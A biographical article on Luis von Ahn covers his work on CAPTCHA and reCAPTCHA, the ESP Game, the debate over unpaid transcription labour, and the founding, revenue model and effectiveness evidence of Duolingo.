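# Luis von Ahn: a professional biography

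## Guatemala City, Duke and the CAPTCHA, 1978–2003

Luis von Ahn (born 19 August 1978) is a Guatemalan-American computer scientist who helped create the CAPTCHA, the distorted-word test that websites use to keep out automated programs, and who co-founded and runs the language-learning company Duolingo. Much of his career has relied on tasks that people can do and computers cannot. He used such tasks first for security and then to get useful work done, though computers can now do far more of them than when he began.

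Von Ahn grew up in Guatemala City. According to Javed (2026), in *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI, User Motivation, and Expanding Beyond*, his mother, a doctor and single parent, spent whatever money she could spare on his education. He went to the American School of Guatemala, a private school that taught in English. He told Javed that most of the neighbours' children probably went to public schools, and that he could see he was years ahead of them. He says this was probably the biggest reason he started Duolingo.

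A 2007 profile in Wired magazine calls von Ahn the son of two doctors, and later accounts say he was raised by a single mother. According to *The Player*, a 2007 profile in Smithsonian magazine, his father was a professor of medicine who separated from his mother when von Ahn was a toddler. His mother had given up her practice to raise him, but the household may not have been short of money, since the profile says that she and her eleven siblings had inherited one of Guatemala's largest candy companies. It attributes part of his business sense to hearing the twelve of them argue about how to run the company.

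When he was eight, his mother bought him a Commodore 64, an early home computer. He had wanted a Nintendo and was upset. By high school he had a summer job at an aunt's marshmallow factory, where he networked the computers. To apply to universities in the United States, he had to take the Test of English as a Foreign Language, which required a trip to El Salvador that cost him more than $1,200. The experience left him with a low opinion of the testing industry, and Duolingo later built its own English test.

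Von Ahn graduated in mathematics from Duke University in 2000 and began a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His adviser was Manuel Blum, a cryptographer and theoretical computer scientist. Some of von Ahn's first research there was in steganography, which hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. In 2002 he, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford published a formal definition of secrecy in steganography. Under their definition, a scheme is secret if no efficient program can tell traffic with hidden messages from ordinary traffic. They also proved that two people who share a secret key can achieve this kind of secrecy.

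### Yahoo's bots and the Gimpy puzzle

In September 2000 Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon about the company's trouble with bots, programs that pose as people online. *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (Robinson, 2002) reports that companies were running bots in Yahoo's chat rooms to push products or gather personal information, and that spammers were using them to open hundreds of free accounts.

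Blum liked the problem because it sounded impossible. A program had to grade a test that people could pass but programs could not. He and von Ahn tried IQ tests, psychological tests and tests of distinguishing jokes from serious remarks. Blum recalled in Newventurist's *CMU innovation* (2013) that existing programs did better than people on each one.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a scanned image of printed text into machine-readable text by separating the marks on the page into characters and matching each one to a letter. In 2000 it needed clean print, but Blum noticed that people could read crumpled newspapers and stop signs under snow or graffiti. Henry Baird, an OCR specialist at the Palo Alto Research Center, and colleagues at Berkeley tried three of the best commercial systems on deliberately degraded words. Robinson reports that on most of the words, the software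 could not offer even a wrong guess at a single letter.

Scott Crosby, an undergraduate, introduced Blum to GIMP, a free image editor, which suggested how a program could mark a test it could not pass. The program picks a word, draws it and stretches the drawing as if the word lay on a rubber sheet. Because the program chose the word, it has the answer stored and does not need to read the distorted image.

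Von Ahn turned this into Gimpy. The program takes seven words at random from a dictionary of 850 and draws them distorted and overlapping in one picture, and the visitor has to type any three. Most people can do this, but a bot that had the dictionary and guessed at random would pass about once in three million tries. Manber feared that the full puzzle would put off real customers, so Yahoo adopted EZ-Gimpy, which shows one distorted word on a noisy background.

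The group called its tests CAPTCHAs, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In a CAPTCHA, the judge is a computer. "Public" means attackers may know everything about the test except the random choices it makes for each visitor. An early version of Pix, in which visitors saw six pictures of an object and had to name it, did not meet this requirement because anyone with the picture database could look up the label. The group fixed this by randomly distorting the pictures.

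### The formal definition

Von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford presented the idea at Eurocrypt, a cryptography conference, in 2003. Their paper, *CAPTCHA*, starts from the fact that nobody can prove that programs will never pass a test that people pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it. Similarly, cryptographers cannot prove that factoring large numbers is hard, so they assume it and then prove that breaking a given scheme would mean factoring efficiently. *CAPTCHA* takes the same approach, with an unsolved AI problem in place of factoring.

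Von Ahn and his coauthors define an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f). S is a set of instances, such as pictures of distorted words, D is a probability distribution over those instances, and f gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly with probability above a threshold δ. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and runs in time at most τ. They call the problem hard if no current program manages this and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. They accept that this makes hardness a matter of professional opinion at a given date, and they point out that cryptographers' trust in the difficulty of factoring also rests on consensus.

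A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a fraction α of the population passes it with probability greater than β. Only experiments can establish this, and the results vary between groups. For example, colour-blind people may fail a test that depends on colour.

The definition of a CAPTCHA uses a third number, η. People must be able to pass the test in the sense just given, and there must be a way to turn any program that passes with probability greater than η into a solution to a hard AI problem. Cryptographers call such a conversion a reduction.

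The paper's worked example is a test named MATCHA. It shows a picture and a distorted picture, and asks whether the second is a distortion of the first. A wrong answer fails, a correct yes passes, and a correct no brings another round. Suppose that someone has a program, B, that does well at this. The open problem is to take a distorted picture and find the original in a known collection. To solve it, pair the distorted picture with every picture in the collection, run B on each pair, keep the pictures for which B answers yes, and choose one of those at random. If the collection holds N pictures and B passes the test with probability η, this finds the right original with probability at least

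η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

The guarantee is weak unless B almost always passes. With a thousand pictures, a B that passes 99% of the time yields a solver with a guaranteed success rate of only about 5%, because rare false matches add up over a thousand comparisons. If B passes 99.99% of the time, the guaranteed rate rises to 83%.

For tests like Yahoo's, the reduction is nearly trivial, because passing the test is the same as solving the AI problem, which is to read words distorted in just the way the test distorts them. Von Ahn and his co-authors acknowledge that they have no proof that a program that passes Yahoo's test could read text distorted in other ways.

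They also show how to amplify a small gap between human and computer success rates. If the best program passes one time in ten, a site that requires two passes in a row cuts its chances to one in a hundred. People also make mistakes, so the site has to allow for some failures, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. Halving the gap means visitors face about four times as many puzzles.

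### The win-win argument

Von Ahn and his coauthors argued that a CAPTCHA based on a useful AI problem is beneficial whether or not anyone breaks it. Until it is broken, websites can use it to tell people from programs. If someone breaks it, they have solved a useful AI problem. Factoring lacks this second benefit because a fast way to factor numbers is useful mainly for breaking codes.

One use they had in mind came from von Ahn's earlier work. A program that recognises distorted pictures would let two people hide messages in the photographs they exchange, even if a censor distorts every photograph on the way. The sender uses a shared key to choose pictures whose labels encode the message, and the receiver's program recovers the labels from the distorted copies. Each picture yields the right bit somewhat more than half the time, so the sender uses many pictures for each bit and the receiver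 takes the most common result.

An early success in breaking a CAPTCHA seemed to support the argument. In 2002 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley described a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time, which they regarded as progress in text recognition generally.

But the argument assumes that attackers have no methods much better than those AI researchers already know. Von Ahn and colleagues state this assumption, and they hoped that even malicious programmers would advance the field. However, a spammer with a working solver has good reason to keep it secret, which leaves the website unprotected and teaches researchers nothing. Some breaks are also too narrow to be useful to researchers. Robinson writes that Malik thought dedicated programs for each puzzle were probably feasible, but that a simple change to the puzzle would defeat them.

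An attacker also does not necessarily need a program. When the search engine AltaVista added a similar test, bogus submissions fell by 95%, but at Yahoo account abuse kept rising. Manber could not tell whether the abusers were solving the puzzles or bypassing them, but at least some companies seemed to be using people who opened accounts for hours a day. When people open the accounts by hand, the site remains exposed and the AI problem remains unsolved, so neither half of the win-win holds.

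Computers eventually learned to read distorted text. *The Surprising Secrets Behind Those CAPTCHA Images* cites a 2014 analysis by Google in which AI solved the hardest variant with 99.8% accuracy. Because current programs could pass, such text no longer qualified as a CAPTCHA under the 2003 definition. The promised advance in AI had also arrived, though the accuracy figure does not show whether CAPTCHAs hastened it. Blum had expected this, telling Robinson in 2002 that he did not believe people had any intellectual ability that computers could not match.

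### Credit for the invention

The distorted-text test predates von Ahn's time at Carnegie Mellon. In 1997 Andrei Broder and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation, which ran AltaVista, wanted to stop programs that submitted thousands of web pages to push up a site's ranking. In April 1998 Mark Lillibridge, Martín Abadi, Krishna Bharat and Broder applied for a patent titled *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*. It describes a server that picks random characters, draws them in mixed fonts, stretches them, lays them over a background such as a maze and gives the visitor about five minutes to type them in. It also describes a spoken version.

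Eran Reshef, Gili Raanan and Eilon Solan, of the security company Sanctum, worked on the same idea in parallel. Their patent application, *Method and system for discriminating a human action from a computerized action*, also covers challenges based on sound, video and language understanding. Naor described the general principle in *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished manuscript that the Eurocrypt paper dates to 1997. He proposed that a web service set each user a problem that people find easy but the best known programs often fail.

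According to Robinson, the Carnegie Mellon group did not know of AltaVista's system when it began. By 2003 the group credited Naor with the crucial intuitions but noted that he had no concrete test or formal definition. It also credited AltaVista with a test that worked well but aimed only to defeat off-the-shelf OCR. Its paper does not cite Sanctum. The group added the name, a definition precise enough to support proofs, and a public project, with a website from 2000, that invited researchers to attack a whole family of tests. Broder praised Blum for seeing that the problem was much more than a nuisance for two companies. Newventurist reports that Blum and von Ahn considered commercialising the test but did not pursue a joint licence with the holders of the earlier patent.

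The US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the work, gives a different origin story in *CAPTCHA and reCAPTCHA*. It says the idea came from an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, which students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT flooded with six billion automated votes. Von Ahn and colleagues describe such a poll, which the website Slashdot ran in November 1999, but only as an example of where a CAPTCHA would help, and they report 21,156 votes for MIT and 21,032 for Carnegie Mellon. The Yahoo account is better supported, because Robinson's article, from the project's early years, and Blum's own recollection both begin with Yahoo.

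Blum probably coined the word CAPTCHA. He told Newventurist that he wanted a name that sounded like "gotcha" and reached CAPTCHA after many attempts, and Science News also credits him. A 2008 version of Wikipedia's *CAPTCHA* credits all four Eurocrypt authors and gives the year as 2000, while other accounts say 2003. The 2003 date cannot be right because Robinson used the word in print in April 2002, and the Eurocrypt paper lists a CAPTCHA web page from 2000 among its references.

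## Human computation, the MacArthur Fellowship and the sale of reCAPTCHA, 2003–2009

Passing a CAPTCHA takes mental effort, but the answer has no use afterward. While still Blum's student, von Ahn began looking for ways to get useful answers from people. According to Carnegie Mellon Today's *Brilliant Young Scientist Luis von Ahn Earns $500,000 MacArthur Foundation "Genius Grant"* (2006), he and Blum thought people were wasting millions of hours on online games such as solitaire, and that an interesting enough game could put some of that time to use.

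In his doctoral thesis, *Human computation* (2005), von Ahn defined human computation as a way of using people's mental effort on problems that computers cannot yet solve. It treats people as processors in a large distributed computer, each doing a small part of a job. Unlike processors, people need a reason to take part, and they may make mistakes or cheat, so the system also has to check their answers.

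In their 2011 survey, *Human Computation*, Quinn and Bederson found the phrase "human computation" in philosophy and psychology as early as 1838, but they trace its modern use to von Ahn's thesis and the work that led to it. They count a system as human computation only if it directs what people do and the problem is one that a computer might someday solve. They exclude Wikipedia because its authors choose which articles to write.

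People take part in human computation for different reasons. *Human Computation*, a 2011 book by Law and von Ahn, covers online markets that pay people for small tasks, games that people play for fun, and tests that people must pass to use a website. Von Ahn's own systems were mostly games and tests.

### The ESP Game

The ESP Game gets people to label pictures. In 2003 search engines found pictures mainly by their file names and the text around them, which often had little to do with what the pictures showed. Von Ahn built the game with Laura Dabbish, a fellow graduate student, and they described it in 2004.

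The game pairs strangers at random and shows both the same picture. They cannot communicate, and they score only when both have typed the same word. The instructions do not ask them to describe the picture, but they naturally guess words about it because it is the only thing they have in common. In an example from von Ahn and Dabbish's *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", while the other types "handbag" and then "purse". "Purse" becomes a label for the picture, and the next picture appears. A pair has two and a half minutes and earns a large bonus for agreeing on 15 pictures. They can skip a hard picture only if both pass.

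The next time the game uses that picture, "purse" is a taboo word, which players may not type. Each new agreement adds another taboo word, and the game shows up to six. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected early labels to be general, such as "man", and wanted to push later pairs towards more specific words. When pairs keep passing on a picture, the game retires it for several months.

Players could cheat by arranging to type "a" for every picture. To make this harder, the server started games only every 30 seconds, so that friends who logged in together would probably get different partners, and it did not pair players who shared an internet address. If players suddenly began agreeing much faster, the server could pair them with recordings of earlier games. It also used recordings when only one person was online. In *Games With a Purpose*, an interview for the US television series NOVA, von Ahn described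 a laboratory test in which everyone played with a recording. Those who thought they had a live partner liked the game significantly more.

Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. More than 80% of them played on more than one day, and 33 played over 1,000 games each. On average, a pair produced nearly four labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing continuously could put one label on each of the 425 million pictures in Google's index in 31 days.

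Von Ahn and Dabbish tested the labels in three ways. They picked ten labels at random, including "car", "smiling" and "Witherspoon", and searched for pictures that had them. Every picture they retrieved fitted its label. They then asked 15 people who had not played to describe each of 20 pictures in six words. For every picture, the three words these people used most were among the game's labels. Another 15 people looked at six of the game's labels for each of 20 pictures. On average, they would have used 5.1 of the six to describe the picture to someone who could not see it, and they thought 0.1 had nothing to do with the picture.

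These results are good, but the tests were small. The last two tests each used 20 pictures from the 1,023 that already had more than five labels, so they may have left out pictures that players found hard to agree on.

Von Ahn later wrote that the game launched on 25 October 2003 and gathered more than 10 million labels within a few months. The 2004 paper gives the August launch date and a total of about 1.3 million labels four months later, so play must have sped up considerably if the 10 million figure is right.

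After press coverage of the game, Google invited von Ahn to give a talk. He went with Blum, and Google then licensed the game, a deal von Ahn described to NOVA as "a fairly good payday". By September 2006 the company had its own version, Google Image Labeler. Google's vice president of engineering, Eustace (2006), credited it to von Ahn's "groundbreaking work" in a post titled *Congratulations, Luis von Ahn*.

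### Obvious labels

Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that played Google's version without looking at the pictures. It used only the taboo words and scored each possible guess t by

P(t) × ∏ P(s | t).

Here P(t) is how common t is among all labels, and P(s | t) is how often s was already on a picture that received the label t. The product runs over the taboo words s. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", the program tried "wheels" and "vehicle" before it matched its human partner's guess with "truck".

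The program found a match on 69% of all pictures, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. These figures imply a match on only about one in ten of the pictures with no taboo words. So the game needed people to supply the first label, but a program could often guess a label they would add next.

Robertson and colleagues blamed the scoring. A player who recognises an oak gains little by typing "oak", because a stranger is much more likely to type "tree". Taboo words were meant to correct this, but they often led players to synonyms or related words. For example, 81% of the pictures labelled "guy" also had the label "man". Robertson and colleagues used their model to measure how much information each label added to the ones before it. A label with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, and the average fell from 9.2 bits for the first label to 7.5 for the fifth.

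This is consistent with the 2004 tests, which checked whether the labels were correct. A search engine that already has millions of pictures of cars gains little from another correct "car" label. Google had tried to encourage specific labels by awarding 50 to 150 points per match, but Robertson and colleagues thought the difference was too small. They proposed basing the points on how unpredictable a word was, given the existing labels.

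Others had noticed the problem earlier. In a Wall Street Journal column, *Computer Scientists Pull a Tom Sawyer To Finish Grunt Work*, Gomes (2007) quotes no defence of the games on this point, and von Ahn agreed that they worked best for relatively simple tasks. He also called human labour a stopgap. He expected computers to solve image recognition within about 20 years, but only with a research breakthrough that he could not begin to describe.

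The labels could help train programs to recognise objects, which requires many labelled examples. Von Ahn planned to give his database to researchers, according to Smithsonian magazine. Peekaboom, a game he released in 2005, added the location of each object. One player sees a picture and a word from the ESP Game, while the other starts with a blank screen. The first player uncovers small circles of the picture until the second guesses the word.

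Von Ahn called such projects "games with a purpose". Making them fun was often the hardest part. He distrusted players' reports of whether they enjoyed a game, so he paid people five dollars to play for half an hour. Halfway through, the experimenter made an excuse and left, telling them to stay and do whatever they liked on the computer. If they kept playing, he counted the game as fun.

### Carnegie Mellon and the MacArthur Fellowship

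Von Ahn became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in 2006, after a year as a postdoctoral fellow, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Luis von Ahn* (2006). Carnegie Mellon Today also says he joined the faculty that summer, though some accounts date his professorship to 2005, the year of his doctorate. He had offers from elsewhere, but told Carnegie Mellon University that he was happy there, wanted to keep working with Blum, and thought it was the best opportunity for Dabbish, by then his fiancée and also an assistant professor there. In 2008 he began teaching a course called Science of the Web, which combined graph theory and game theory with social science.

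In September 2006 von Ahn received a MacArthur Fellowship, which paid $500,000 over five years with no conditions on how he spent it. The foundation chose him for work that combined cryptography with artificial and natural intelligence to address problems of "profound theoretical and practical importance". It cited his research on steganography, the CAPTCHA and two games that turned image labelling into a competition.

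Von Ahn told NOVA that people used to call his work cool but ask how it was science, and that they stopped asking after the award. He later received the 2011 Grace Murray Hopper Award, which the National Inventors Hall of Fame (2022) lists with his Packard and Sloan fellowships. He also received a Presidential Early Career Award in 2012, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Luis von Ahn*, and the 2018 Lemelson-MIT Prize, which Quartz's *Luis von Ahn* mentions.

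### How reCAPTCHA worked

A game has to attract players, but millions of people were already solving CAPTCHAs because websites required it. In 2007 von Ahn told Carnegie Mellon University that people solved at least 60 million a day and spent about ten seconds on each, or more than 150,000 hours a day in total. That year his team launched reCAPTCHA, which used this effort to transcribe old books and newspapers. Intel supported the project, and websites could install it for free.

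A test needs a known answer, but transcription is useful only for words whose answer nobody knows. *reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 paper in *Science* by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, explains how they combined testing with transcription by showing each visitor a pair of words.

Two OCR programs read a scanned page, and the system marks a word as suspicious if they disagree about it or if their reading is not in an English dictionary. About 96% of suspicious words had been misread by at least one program, and 99.74% of the rest had been read correctly by both. The system distorts the suspicious word further and shows it, in random order, with a control word that has a known answer. A visitor who types the control word correctly passes, and the system records the other answer as a plausible guess.

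In the paper's example, the suspicious word is "morning" and the control word is "overlooks". Each visitor who types "overlooks" correctly casts one vote for whatever they typed as the other word. Each OCR program's reading counts as half a vote, and an answer needs at least 2.5 votes to be accepted. If the first two visitors type "morning" and one of the OCR programs also read it that way, the answer has enough votes. If neither program did, a third visitor must type "morning" too. When the first three visitors give the same answer and it matches neither program's reading, the word also becomes a control word for other visitors.

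If people disagree, the system shows the word to more of them and chooses the answer with the most votes. It discards a word as unreadable if six people ask for a different one before it has an accepted answer.

About 68% of the suspicious words needed only two human answers. Under the voting rule, two matching human answers are enough only if an OCR program gave the same reading, so a program had already produced the accepted reading for most of the suspicious words. People were often choosing between the programs' readings and only sometimes supplying a new one.

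Control words also made the test more secure. There were more than 100,000 of them, all words that both OCR programs had failed to read. Programs that could solve some ordinary CAPTCHAs more than 90% of the time failed every reCAPTCHA in the team's tests. The win-win argument for CAPTCHAs was also stronger for reCAPTCHA, because its distortions came partly from real faded print. Control words made up about 4% of the words in scanned books, so a program that could read half of them would raise OCR accuracy by about two percentage points.

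### Accuracy and output

To test accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues took 50 articles from the New York Times archive, from five different years between 1860 and 1970. Two professionals transcribed them to provide the correct text.

| Method | Errors in 24,080 words | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| reCAPTCHA | 216 | 99.1% |
| One standard OCR program | 3,976 | 83.5% |

The professionals' transcription originally contained 189 errors, so reCAPTCHA was nearly as accurate. The team corrected the professionals' text wherever it found a mistake while checking reCAPTCHA's errors, so it would have missed any mistake that both had made. The comparison with one OCR program also overstates what people contributed, because some of the improvement came from the second program. Only 7.3% of the words were misread by both programs, so someone who always chose the better of the two readings would have reached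 about 92.7% accuracy.

In reCAPTCHA's first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion challenges and deciphered over 440 million suspicious words. The team estimated that this was equivalent to about 17,600 books, assuming that each book had 100,000 words and that people transcribed the suspicious quarter while OCR handled the rest. By the summer of 2008, more than 40,000 websites had registered and people were deciphering over four million words a day.

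### The sale to Google

Von Ahn founded ReCaptcha Inc. in 2008 as a spin-off from Carnegie Mellon, according to Zlatos (2009). Google announced on 16 September 2009 that it had bought the company. In *Teaching computers to read*, the post on Google's blog, von Ahn and Cathcart (2009) wrote that Google wanted to protect its products better against spam and fraud and to improve the scanning behind Google Books and Google News Archive Search. More than 100,000 websites were using reCAPTCHA by then. Zlatos reports that the companies did not disclose the terms.

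Von Ahn was 31 when Google bought reCAPTCHA, and by his own account his earlier deal with the company was a licence for the ESP Game. Quartz, however, credits him with selling two companies to Google in his twenties.

Google later added tests in which visitors identified objects in pictures. Computers could by then read distorted words, which made the original test less useful for security. Google closed the book-transcribing version in 2018.

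### The objection to unpaid work

Gomes began his 2007 column by accusing computer scientists of tricking web users into "toiling without pay for some of the world's richest companies". He was half joking, and went on to say that nothing nefarious was happening. Von Ahn had also made light of the issue. When he spoke at Google in 2006, his host said that von Ahn's research interests included "encouraging people to work for free".

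ESP Game players chose to play, but people who met reCAPTCHA had to solve it to get something else, such as an email account. Most did not know what it was for. Yong (2008) wrote in *Using our powers for good* that most were "completely unaware that they're helping out", and von Ahn told NOVA that about 300 million people had helped to digitise books and that "Most of them don't know it".

Riley and Mason-Wilkes (2023), in *Dark citizen science*, compare reCAPTCHA with Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify pictures of galaxies. The tasks are similar, but Galaxy Zoo's volunteers know the purpose, choose to take part and can stop whenever they like. Riley and Mason-Wilkes argue that reCAPTCHA obtained unpaid labour for Google without meeting any of these conditions.

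Von Ahn argued that reCAPTCHA made use of time people were already spending on CAPTCHAs. In a 2018 talk reported by Blue (2018) in *Humans Help Solve Problems Computers Can't*, he put that time at 500,000 hours a day. His team's own figures suggest that reCAPTCHA took users no longer than a conventional CAPTCHA. In a test with 1,000 people in each group, a reCAPTCHA took 13.06 seconds on average and a conventional CAPTCHA took 13.51, a difference that was not statistically significant.

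The Cordite Poetry Review repeats an estimate that people have put 819 million unpaid hours into reCAPTCHA, worth about $6.1 billion in wages. Many of them would have spent much the same time on another CAPTCHA, which weakens attempts to put a price on the work. But this does not explain why users were not asked, or why Google should keep the profit.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California considered part of the dispute in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.* (2016). Gabriela Rojas-Lozano had encountered a two-word reCAPTCHA while opening a Gmail account in 2014. She argued that Google had deceived users by not telling them that the second word had no security purpose and that the company profited from their answers. She sought damages for herself and other users.

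Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the claims in February 2016. According to Mondaq's summary, she reasoned that Google's profit was not a loss to the user, who spent only a few seconds on the task, and that Rojas-Lozano could cite no case in which someone was owed pay for transcribing a single word. Courthouse News reported that Corley also said the plaintiff's lawyer should have asked Rojas-Lozano whether she would still have completed the test if she had known its purpose.

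The decision rested on consumer law and did not settle whether the arrangement was fair. In *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs*, the law professor Goldman (2016) highlighted the finding that completing a CAPTCHA was neither a "good" nor a "service" under the statute. He did not fully understand what it was instead, but expected other defendants to cite the ruling.

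## Founding Duolingo and taking it public, 2009–2021

After selling reCAPTCHA to Google in 2009, von Ahn wanted to work on education, and his doctoral student Severin Hacker needed a thesis topic. Hacker had come to Carnegie Mellon from Switzerland, where he had studied computer science at ETH Zurich. In an interview published by McDowell (2025), von Ahn says they first thought of teaching mathematics, because both were "math nerds". They chose languages instead because of English. Von Ahn told Javed that people who know English can earn more in almost every country, and that nearly two billion people are learning it, about twice as many as are learning mathematics. They planned to teach English free over the internet, and decided they might as well teach other languages too.

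*Founders*, an account from the investor Kleiner Perkins, instead starts with von Ahn asking Hacker how they could get 100 million people to translate the web into every language for free. Hacker has also called Duolingo a "happy mistake" that came out of a plan to translate websites. The two accounts are compatible because the first version of Duolingo both taught languages and produced translations.

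Sources date Duolingo's start to either 2009 or 2011. Von Ahn and Hacker started the project at Carnegie Mellon in 2009, with money from von Ahn's MacArthur Fellowship and a National Science Foundation grant. They incorporated the company in August 2011, according to the *Prospectus* for its 2021 initial public offering. A private test began at the end of November 2011, and the site opened to everyone on 19 June 2012, when about 500,000 people were on the waiting list.

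Von Ahn was Hacker's supervisor, which could have made their partnership unequal. Before they started the company, Hacker brought him a handwritten page headed "Our Agreement", and von Ahn signed it. One of its five points was that they would share all decisions on hiring and firing. Their first investor, Union Square Ventures, led a $3.3 million round in October 2011. Von Ahn later learned that the firm had not expected an education business to make money and had backed him because he had sold a company to Google.

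Von Ahn had wanted to be a professor since he was a teenager, but he found he did not like the job and got more satisfaction from building things than from writing papers. He gave up full-time academic work to run Duolingo, and Masters of Scale's *Duolingo’s battle for learning in an AI world* lists him as a consulting professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Hacker, who became Duolingo's chief technology officer, finished his doctorate in 2014 by writing every Sunday for a year.

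### Paying for lessons with translations

In 2006 von Ahn had published a list of problems that future games with a purpose might solve. One was translation, through a game for two players who did not speak the same language. Duolingo's first business model also aimed to get translation done, but by language learners instead of game players.

Learners practised by translating text from real web pages. Several people translated the same passage, and the site used comparisons and ratings to find the best version. Matching answers, as in the ESP Game, would not have been enough, because two good translations of a sentence may differ. Clients paid Duolingo for the finished translations.

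This model also addressed part of the objection to reCAPTCHA. Learners still did unpaid work for a company, but they got free lessons in return, and translating gave them practice.

By 2015 Duolingo was selling translations to CNN and other clients. It later gave up the translation business and relied on an English test, advertisements and subscriptions. Von Ahn leaves translation out of his recent accounts of these years. He told Javed that Duolingo made no money for its first four or five years, and McDowell quotes him saying it had "zero revenue, absolutely zero" when an investor valued it at about half a billion dollars. That cannot be literally true if CNN was already paying by then, though the income may have been too small for him to count.

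From 2013, Duolingo also relied on volunteers to build many of its courses. The company ended the volunteer programme in March 2021, a few months before it went public, and gave contributors one-time cash awards.

### The English test and the freemium model

Users who had learned English on Duolingo wrote to ask for a certificate they could show employers. Von Ahn looked into it in 2014 and found that people were spending billions of dollars a year on standardised tests, which they had to take at a testing centre. He had once had to travel to El Salvador for such a test. People take the Duolingo English Test online at home, and it costs less. Its questions get harder or easier depending on how well the person is doing.

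Getting universities to accept scores from Duolingo's English test was the hard part. Yale's undergraduate admissions office was the first to do so, and by June 2021 more than 3,000 higher education programmes accepted them. People bought about 344,000 tests in 2020. In 2025 von Ahn said that 98 of the top 100 American universities accepted the test and that he expected it to overtake the Test of English as a Foreign Language in volume that year.

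The test alone did not pay for the free lessons. Von Ahn says that in 2016 an investor from San Francisco flew to Pittsburgh after closing her investment, took him to a bar, got him drunk and told him he had to make money. Von Ahn probably meant the funding round that Google Capital led in June 2015, which valued Duolingo at about $470 million.

When he passed the message on to the staff, then 100 to 150 people by his estimate, nobody wanted to do it. They had joined to provide free education and asked why the company needed money, a reaction he called "a revolt" when he spoke to Javed. He asked how they thought he would pay their salaries, and they pointed out that he had been paying them so far. They took about six months to accept the idea.

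The company settled on a freemium model. Anyone can take the courses for free, with an advertisement at the end of each lesson, and subscribers pay to remove the advertisements and get extra features. Duolingo launched the subscription in 2017, and by March 2021 about 5% of monthly users were paying for it. In the first quarter of 2021, subscriptions brought in 72% of revenue, advertising 17%, and the English test and other sources 11%.

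The advertisements bring in some money directly and also give users a reason to subscribe. Von Ahn told Masters of Scale that showing two advertisements after a lesson instead of one makes a huge difference to how many people pay. Showing too many would drive free users away, and in 2026 he put user growth ahead of revenue.

He likes the model partly because subscribers tend to be wealthier and live in richer countries, so they in effect pay for everyone else's education. In 2021 Duolingo told investors that people could use the app for as long as they liked without paying. In 2026, however, he said that people do not have to pay to progress, but that those who don't "sort of cannot do too much per hour".

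### Motivation before efficiency

Von Ahn thinks the hardest part of learning alone is staying motivated. He estimates that an English speaker needs about 500 hours to learn Spanish. He compares learning a language to exercise, where the choice between a treadmill and an elliptical trainer may matter a little, but using one every day matters much more. Pupils have to stay in school even when it frustrates them, whereas someone on Duolingo can switch to Instagram with one click.

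Duolingo borrows heavily from games. Lessons take about two minutes, and they have progress bars because people like to fill them. A streak counts how many days in a row someone has completed a lesson. Leaderboards rank people in small groups by the points they earn in a week. The company first thought of ranking friends against one another, but friends are rarely equally committed, and von Ahn says strangers with similar habits make better rivals.

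The app also sends reminders to people who have not practised. The reminders originally stopped after five days without a response. Von Ahn suggested telling people this in the last one, which said that the reminders did not seem to be working and would stop for now. He had not meant it to be manipulative, but it brought many people back, apparently because they felt that Duolingo was giving up on them. Internet users began joking about Duolingo's passive-aggressive owl mascot, and the company later used the jokes in its advertising.

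Many of these features went through A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users see different versions and the company compares how they behave. In 2021 Duolingo reported running more than 500 such tests a quarter. It also used its data in a program called BirdBrain, which estimates how likely each learner is to get a given exercise right so that the app can choose exercises that are neither too easy nor too hard.

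### Does the app teach?

In 2012 Duolingo paid for a study of its Spanish course, though the researchers collected and analysed the data independently. For *Duolingo Effectiveness Study*, Vesselinov and Grego (2012) drew a random sample from users who had volunteered. All were adult native English speakers in the United States who were not advanced in Spanish. The 196 people who began the study took a college placement test and were due to retake it after eight weeks.

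Participants in the final analysis gained an average of 91.4 points, or 8.1 points per hour of study. Placement in second-semester Spanish required 270 points, so a complete beginner gaining about eight points an hour would need roughly 34 hours to reach that score, with a 95% confidence interval of 26 to 49 hours. Duolingo later advertised itself as more effective than a university course.

The study does not support a claim that strong. It had no classroom group, and the comparison with a semester comes entirely from the test's cut-off score. The final sample was only 88 people, according to Compare Language Apps' *Statistical Analysis*, so more than half of those who began are missing from the result. The researchers had asked for at least 30 hours of study and emailed reminders twice a week, but only 22 people studied that long. The 34-hour figure therefore describes people who kept going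 and is little evidence about a typical user.

Vesselinov and Grego named motivation as the main factor in how much people gained per hour of study, based on a comparison of people's reasons for studying. Those preparing to travel gained the most, and those studying out of personal interest gained the least. The finding supports von Ahn less than it seems to, because it does not show that streaks or leaderboards help anyone learn.

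*Compare Language Apps* lists beginners' results on the same kind of test for seven language products. Duolingo was the slowest at 34 hours, compared with 21 for Babbel and 13 for Rosetta Stone. The ranking is rough because the studies were done between 2012 and 2019 with different groups of people, and Duolingo has changed a great deal since 2012.

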